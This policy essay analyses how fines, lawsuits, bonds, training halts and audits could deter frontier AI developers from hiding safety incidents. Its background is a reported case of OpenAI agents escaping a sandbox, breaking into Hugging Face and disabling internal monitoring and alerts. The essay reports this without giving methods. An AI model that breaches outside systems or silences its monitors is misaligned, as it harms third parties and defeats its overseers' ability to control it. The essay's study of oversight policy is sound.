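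In Europe, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv story that OpenAI had notified the EU under the act. Both accounts could be true if the notice came after the post.

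In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI defined such incidents as conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. This rule would probably have covered the Hugging Face incident, but it would not cover agents that took over part of OpenAI's own network and went no further.

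### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and subpoenaed the company on September 30. He sued on November 16, alleging that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate monitoring.

The lawsuit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, rather than on SB 53's duty to report incidents. It asks the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The complaint names no executives but leaves room for up to 100 more defendants.

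OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the civil penalties would total $400,000. They could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI had misled. The lawsuit's demand for OpenAI's profits could matter more than either penalty, but it may be hard to show how much OpenAI earned from an unsafe test.

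The difference between 80 and 27 does not prove concealment. If the other incidents also fell below SB 53's threshold, that law did not require OpenAI to report them to California, and OpenAI had no general duty to publish them. It could still have misled the public about how well it controlled its models, which is closer to what the state alleges.

The state had a much clearer right to information once it had served a subpoena. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered with public documents, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If the state can prove that OpenAI knowingly withheld material it had to produce, that would be a much stronger case of concealment than the company's silence before the investigation.

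OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had been transparent since the incident, published detailed technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office.

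### Whether the lawsuit discourages disclosure

Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Bonta cited its October report that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. He also cited its November study, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers could conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings, or not to look for them.

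Arnold and Llerena had warned of a similar problem before the lawsuit, writing that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out in July that nobody knew how many developers had decided not to mention similar events. Bonta would have had much less evidence against a company that had 80 undisclosed incidents and had published nothing.

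However, the lawsuit is weaker evidence against disclosing an incident that has an outside victim. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and told OpenAI about it, so OpenAI could hardly have counted on keeping its role secret. Immunity for anything a company publishes would also be a bad rule, because a developer could avoid liability for a dangerous test by describing it in a blog post.

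The greater risk is to research that companies publish without being required to. A study showing that newer models are harder to supervise is useful to other developers and governments, but OpenAI could easily have withheld it. Prosecutors could reduce the risk by treating such a study as background and basing their case on what the company did or falsely claimed. Bonta sued less than three weeks ago, so it is too early to tell whether developers have become more secretive.

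A broader duty to report would make silence less attractive, since staying silent would break the law. It would work better if honest reports also earned some protection. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but it doesn't stop the attorney general from using them against the company that sent them. It also doesn't guarantee a lower penalty for a developer that reports its own violation, although a court may consider how severe the violation was.

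## What would deter a frontier AI developer

California can fine a large AI developer at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in that much revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The fine needed to deter concealment depends on the gain from it, G, and AI has no official figure for that gain like Boeing's $243.6 million. The estimates here use Anthropic because it recently had to publish its finances. They are illustrative and do not suggest that Anthropic has concealed anything.

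### How much a secret could be worth

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If hiding a fact protected 1% of that value, the gain would be $17.5 billion. At a one-in-three chance of detection, the best estimate for accounting fraud, the penalty would have to exceed $52.5 billion, compared with the roughly $37 billion that Volkswagen's scandal cost it in total.

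Most secrets are probably worth much less. Suppose that telling a regulator about a bad test result would delay a new model by three weeks, and that the model would raise revenue by 10%. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $17 billion that quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. Losing the extra 10% for three weeks would cost Anthropic about $390 million.

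The share sale suggests a third estimate. Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. If keeping a secret had raised the price by 1%, the sellers would have received an extra $0.8 billion in cash, while everyone who kept their shares would have gained only on paper.

The table shows the penalty needed to cancel each gain.

| What the secret protects | Gain | 10% chance of detection | One-in-three chance | 90% chance |
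|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks' head start | $0.39 billion | $3.9 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 1% of the price in a share sale | $0.81 billion | $8.1 billion | $2.4 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 0.1% of the company's value | $1.75 billion | $17.5 billion | $5.3 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 1% of the company's value | $17.5 billion | $175 billion | $52.5 billion | $19.4 billion |
| 10% of the company's value | $175 billion | $1.75 trillion | $525 billion | $194 billion |

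In the worst case, the penalty would equal the whole value of the company. The smallest estimate of the gain may also be too high, because extra revenue brings extra costs. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable charges, was 15%. If Anthropic kept only that share of the extra revenue, the head start would be worth about $59 million, and a $177 million penalty would cancel it if the chance of detection were one in three.

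The European Union's maximum fine is 3% of turnover in the previous financial year, which helps a company that is growing quickly. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*), so the EU could fine it at most about $138 million in 2026, or 0.008% of its first-day value. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 alone was $16.3 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), so next year's maximum will be much higher. Alphabet, Google's owner, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, according to its chief executive (Pichai, *Q4 earnings call*). OpenAI has not published its accounts, but its annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

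| Maximum fine | Amount | Largest gain it cancels at a one-in-three chance |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of California's SB 53 | $1 million | $0.33 million |
| 3% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue | $138 million | $46 million |
| 3% of Anthropic's revenue for January–September 2026 | $1.0 billion | $333 million |
| 3% of OpenAI's annualized revenue | $1.5 billion | $500 million |
| 3% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue | Over $12 billion | Over $4 billion |

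Once it reflects 2026 revenue, the European fine is roughly the right size to deter a company from keeping a secret that saves it a few weeks. It is far too small to deter a trillion-dollar company from keeping a secret that protects 1% of its value, even if detection were certain. California's fine is too small to deter either. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* made the same criticism more cautiously, calling the amount potentially trivial compared with the revenues and market values of the companies covered.

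### Problems with using the company's value

A company's market value reflects all the profits investors expect, and most of those don't depend on any one secret. The gain from hiding something is the difference between the company's value if it stays silent and its value if it discloses. Outsiders can't measure a difference of 1%. On Anthropic's first day of trading, its value fell from $2.01 trillion at the opening price to $1.75 trillion at the close, a drop about 15 times as large as 1% of its closing value ($17.5 billion).

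Some evidence also suggests that disclosure can be cheap. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that a model had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. It also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, as Nolan reported. Investors still bought the shares at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. They might have reacted differently to evidence that Anthropic could not control its best model, so this doesn't show that every disclosure would be cheap. But a developer that expects to lose tens of billions of dollars by reporting an ordinary incident is probably wrong.

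Discovery also usually destroys whatever the secret was protecting. If the truth comes out and Anthropic's value falls by $17.5 billion, the company has lost its gain before anyone fines it. The additional penalty, X, then only has to satisfy

X > G × (1 − p)/p.

At a one-in-three chance of detection, the penalty needed is $35 billion rather than $52.5 billion. The company's total loss is still $52.5 billion, but the market imposes a third of it.

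### Whether customers and investors would do the punishing

Losses in the market might be much larger than that. Karpoff and colleagues found that companies guilty of financial misrepresentation lost about $4.07 for each dollar by which they had inflated their value, including the dollar lost when the share price corrected. At that rate, a developer that inflated its value by $17.5 billion would lose about $71 billion, enough to deter it if the chance of detection were one in three. About $6 billion of the loss would be legal penalties, including those under securities law, which now covers what Anthropic tells its shareholders.

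This is a serious objection to the idea that AI developers need enormous fines, but it rests on a ratio from much smaller companies that had deceived their own investors. Reputational losses tend to disappear when the victims are outsiders. If that happened here, the developer would lose about $24 billion in total, which is too little to deter it if the chance of detection is one in three.

Anthropic's customers could hurt it by leaving. The top five accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion, and Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that many of its largest customers have no long-term contracts. It is less clear what would make them leave. OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, yet its revenue was 50% higher in the third quarter than in the second. Growth stopped only after the disappointing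 debut of its GPT-6.2 model, according to Landymore's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Revenue might have grown even faster without the break-in, but OpenAI's customers seem to have cared more about product quality than about an accident that affected another company.

Stanford Law School's essay describes the theory behind disclosure laws, which is that published information leads investors and customers to abandon bad actors. The essay expresses doubt that this works for AI. Even if the theory is right, a company loses investors and customers this way only if the information comes out.

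Employees may be a better check. In one of its risk warnings, Anthropic noted that many of its staff joined for its safety mission and might leave if they felt the company wasn't living up to it. Employees who own shares have a reason to stay quiet, but it can be a weak one. If disclosure cut the share price by 1%, an engineer with $10 million in stock would lose $100,000.

### The effect on honest developers

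An honest developer with even a 5% chance of wrongly receiving a $52.5 billion penalty would face an expected loss of $2.6 billion, about as much as Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for the third quarter.

Safety research would be among the first things developers cut. Suppose a developer is considering a study of whether its models deceive their supervisors, and expects the results to raise the chance of a wrongful penalty by a tenth of a percentage point. That would add $52.5 million to the study's expected cost. The developer could avoid this cost by skipping the study, and nobody could accuse it of hiding results it didn't have.

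A legislature can reduce this danger by reserving the largest penalties for knowingly withholding a specific result that the law requires developers to report. It could also require certain tests, so that failing to run them is a violation. Credit for confessing would help a company that has already broken the rule. These measures don't remove the problem completely, because a developer may still disagree with its regulator about which results count.

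### A race with one very large prize

In a winner-take-all race, the first company to build a much more capable AI would take most of the value, so a small advantage could be worth more than any fine. Suppose first place is worth $5 trillion more than second, and hiding a test result lets a developer launch early. If that raises its chance of winning from 30% to 31%, hiding the result is worth $50 billion. If the chance of detection is one in three, the penalty would have to exceed $150 billion to deter this, slightly more than the $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit that Anthropic had at the end of September.

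Economists use race models to study how much a shortcut improves the odds. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose between racing and a moratorium. If P is a country's chance of winning when both hold back, its chance when it alone races is

P / (P + (1 − P) × e^(−B)),

where B measures the boost from racing. The boost is 0.15 if the race has an uncertainty of 1 in the model's units. A country with a 50% chance of winning can then raise it to 53.7% by racing, while one with a 90% chance can raise it only to 91.3%. If the same logic applies to companies, a shortcut is worth almost three times as much in a close race as it is to a clear leader.

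An evenly matched company gains 3.7 percentage points in its chance of winning by racing, whether or not its rival races. If only the rival races, the company's chance falls from 50% to 46.3%, and racing too brings it back to 50%. In practice, a rival's cheating may still increase the pressure to race, because a company that falls behind can lose the money it needs to continue. Landymore mentions a Financial Times report that OpenAI struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round after falling behind.

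People take large risks in games that simulate an AI race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes one in which two players repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. The player who makes more progress wins a prize of 100 but may then lose everything, with a probability that depends on how many unsafe choices that player made. The other player keeps what they earned along the way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), 341 people played a race with three levels of risk and often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum chance of losing everything was 90%. The stakes were tiny compared with those of an AI company, and the participants had no board, lawyers or regulator to restrain them.

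These games punish only the winner, whereas in reality the winner may be the one company that nobody can punish. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) identifies a key question as whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. If it could, a developer would fear the penalty only if it expected to lose. Let w be its chance of winning after it conceals. The penalty must then satisfy

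F > G / (p × (1 − w)).

In the example, w is 31%, so the penalty has to exceed $217 billion instead of $150 billion. For a leader that could raise its chance of winning from 79% to 80%, it would have to exceed $750 billion. Fines would therefore work worst against the company closest to winning. They could also come too late. Prosecutors charged Boeing four years after its pilots noticed the change to MCAS, and if the race ended in a catastrophe, there might be nobody left to collect a fine.

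Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two companies that choose how fast to advance while facing a shared risk of disaster. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the companies race forever if the risk is low, and high risk rules out racing, but restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this secrecy as a delay before a company's internal developments become visible.

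By contrast, an older paper, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. This is presumably because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see what it would take to catch up. The paper's model assumes that each team trades safety for speed and that the winner's safety level alone determines whether disaster follows. If both results hold, developers should report dangerous capabilities to a regulator in confidence, and the regulator should decide what rivals need to know.

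None of these models includes a fine for concealment, and all of them assume a single prize that may not exist. So far, the AI market looks more like ordinary competition. OpenAI lost its lead but still has $50 billion in annualized revenue. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which suggests that it cannot charge whatever it likes. Still, a developer that believes in a single prize, even wrongly, will behave as the models predict.

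### What a result on model copying adds

A recent result about a different offense is more encouraging. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, study a company that cheaply imitates a rival's AI model by training its own on the rival's answers. The more answers it uses, the more likely it is that someone will notice. If the regulator catches the company, it pays a penalty S and must leave the market. Its expected profit is

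(1 − d) × R − d × S − C,

where d is the probability of detection, R is its revenue and C is what it pays for the answers. Sen and colleagues prove that whatever price the rival charges, some finite penalty stops the copying completely.

A finite penalty can still be impossibly large. In a simple version of the model, the penalty must be at least the rival's price times the number of potential users, divided by the chance of detecting the smallest possible amount of copying. If price times users is $1 billion and the chance of detection is one in a million, the penalty must be at least $1 quadrillion. Tolerating some copying makes the required penalty much smaller. With one plausible detection curve, allowing twice as much copying roughly halves the penalty needed to prevent copying beyond that amount.

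If detection is reliable, the same reasoning applies to concealment, and a regulator could overlook trivial omissions and save its largest penalties for serious ones. But copying is easier to detect than concealment because the copier has to send a huge number of questions to its victim, which can search its records for suspicious patterns. A hidden test result may leave no trace outside the developer, and a more dangerous result isn't necessarily easier to find. The model also leaves out spending on concealment and assumes the copier can pay the penalty.

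Sen and colleagues accept that penalties don't work when detection is unreliable, so for those cases they propose that the rival release a cheaper model of its own to make copying less profitable. The equivalent for concealment is to lower G. If a regulator could review a bad test result in three days instead of three weeks, the value of hiding it in the earlier example would fall from $390 million to about $56 million.

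### Taking profits, shares or deposits

Some sanctions could scale with the stakes better than an ordinary fine. Forfeiture of profits takes away G, but only from companies that get caught. It is also weaker in AI, where a company can gain a great deal without making a profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and OpenAI recently lost $13.5 billion in a quarter. If the gain is a higher share price or a better position in the race, a court may find no profits to take.

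A fine paid in shares would be large enough to match that kind of gain. The law professor John Coffee proposed in *"No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick"* (1981) that a convicted company issue new shares to a fund for crime victims. This raises the largest F a company can pay, because the fine draws on its expected future profits as well as its cash. A 3% stake in Anthropic would have been worth $52.5 billion at the end of its first day of trading, about 380 times as much as 3% of its 2025 revenue. The company would keep its cash for wages and computing power, and the value of the fine would rise if it won the race.

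The cost would fall on every shareholder, including pension funds that knew nothing of the concealment, but also executives who own stock. It would not necessarily reduce those executives' control of the company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes on its cover a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes in general shareholder matters and no economic rights. A company owned by the seven founders holds that share. Issuing more ordinary shares would dilute the founders' economic stake but not those votes. A government that received the shares directly would also have a financial reason to treat the company leniently afterwards.

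With a bond, the developer deposits money before it trains or releases a model, and loses it if the regulator proves concealment. Governments already require mining companies to post bonds to cover the cleanup of their sites. A bond makes F collectible even if the company later runs out of money or becomes too powerful to sue, but it doesn't change p.

A bond's weakness is its cost to honest companies. If a developer could earn 8% a year on its money and the deposit paid 4%, a $52.5 billion bond would cost it $2.1 billion a year. Anthropic could not have posted a bond that large at the end of 2025, when it had $20.3 billion in cash and short-term investments. A smaller rival probably never could, so large bonds would protect the biggest developers from competition.

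### Stopping sales or training

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). Suspending sales raises F without a new fine. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic would lose $52.5 billion in about 40 weeks if it could not sell anywhere, and customers who switched to a rival might not come back. A suspension limited to Europe would cost much less.

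A developer would still have to pay its bills during a suspension. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, and it can't cancel about 80% of that or must pay it regardless of usage. Those commitments average roughly $0.8 billion a week, so a long suspension could ruin a developer. It could also disrupt the hospitals, software companies and government offices that rely on the developer's models. A regulator might hesitate to impose such a sanction, as prosecutors did with Boeing, which would weaken the threat.

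Stopping a training run does less damage to customers and takes effect earlier. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that governments halt runs that break the rules and make access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on compliance. This would lower G by delaying the next model, the thing a company in a race wants most. The sanction would also take effect before any company has won the race and become too powerful to punish.

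The threat is weaker against a developer that already has its chips. Belfield acknowledges that it would also weaken if companies learned to train leading models with far less computing power or to spread the work over many small sites. Halting a training run deters concealment only if the regulator learns that the developer has hidden something.

### Punishing near misses

Courts could also punish companies for events that almost led to disaster. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages for small accidents that reveal a risk of harm too large for any company to pay for (*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

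Suppose a way of testing models has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but no company could pay $10 trillion, and the courts might not be working after such a catastrophe. If the same kind of test has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a small accident, a court could charge the developer $20 billion for each accident, and the average payment would equal the expected harm. Penalizing small accidents raises both the probability of a penalty and the amount a court can collect. The same reasoning supports fining the owner of a substandard chemical tank before it ruptures.

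The court would have to estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe, and reasonable experts' estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand. American limits on punitive damages are another obstacle, since an accident that does $1 million of damage would normally support a punitive award of about $10 million, not $20 billion.

Heavy liability for near misses, however, gives developers a strong reason to hide them. A company that would owe $20 billion for an accident nobody else has noticed would save $20 billion by keeping quiet. Weil's proposal would mainly make developers more careful. It would make them more honest only if a separate penalty for hiding the accident exceeded $20 billion divided by the chance of getting caught, or if the accident had an outside victim who would notice it.

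In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) would instead reward developers that choose oversight by government-authorized private bodies, by protecting them from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. If a developer lost that protection for lying to its overseer, the penalty for concealment, F, would rise, and regular checks would raise the probability of detection, p. Honest reports would also expose developers to fewer lawsuits. But a company with a secret could decline to join. Overseers might also compete for developers by asking fewer questions, though Ball proposes safeguards against this. His plan partly conflicts with Weil's, since it would remove some of the lawsuits in which courts could award damages for near misses.

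### Executives and auditors

Personal liability changes the penalty for the executive rather than for the company. Executives with large shareholdings are hard to deter with fines. If an executive owns 1% of a $1.75 trillion company, a secret that protects 1% of the company's value protects $175 million of their wealth. With a one-in-three chance of detection and a 20% chance of conviction after that, a fine would have to exceed $2.6 billion to outweigh that gain. Prison sentences don't have to grow with someone's wealth in the same way, so they may be the more useful threat. But prosecutors would still have to prove what the executive knew, which gives executives a reason to avoid learning what their company is hiding.

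Routine audits raise p, the probability of detection. Belfield expects that regulators could concentrate on the 5 to 10 biggest companies, so the government could afford to station inspectors permanently at each one, which it couldn't do for every restaurant or factory.

Different audits detect different kinds of concealment. Belfield describes a proposal for checking data centers by sending coded challenges to random chips, which would respond too slowly if they were busy with a secret training run. The auditor would learn nothing about the content of the work, so this could expose an unreported run but not a bad result from a known one. To find a hidden result, an auditor would need access to test records, internal messages and the people who ran the tests. The EU can fine a company just for refusing to provide such information.

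Early audits also reduce G, because a developer gains little from a secret that comes out before the developer can use it. The earlier formula, G × (1 − p)/p, gives the fine required if discovery wipes out the gain. The table applies this formula to a secret worth $17.5 billion.

| Chance that auditors find the result before launch | Fine required |
|---|---|
| One in three | $35 billion |
| 90% | $1.9 billion |
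| 95% | $0.9 billion |
| 99% | $0.2 billion |

If the chance of detection is 95%, the fine needed for deterrence is slightly less than 3% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The maximum European fine could then be enough to deter a company from hiding even a secret worth 1% of a trillion-dollar company.

A 95% chance of detection is far higher than researchers have estimated for fraud or cartels, and a developer would try to lower it. It could keep a result out of the official test records or discuss it only in person. It could also try to limit what auditors see, as OpenAI did with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. A developer could prepare for a fixed list of questions as easily as Volkswagen prepared for emissions tests, so inspectors would need to choose for themselves which records to open and which employees to interview.
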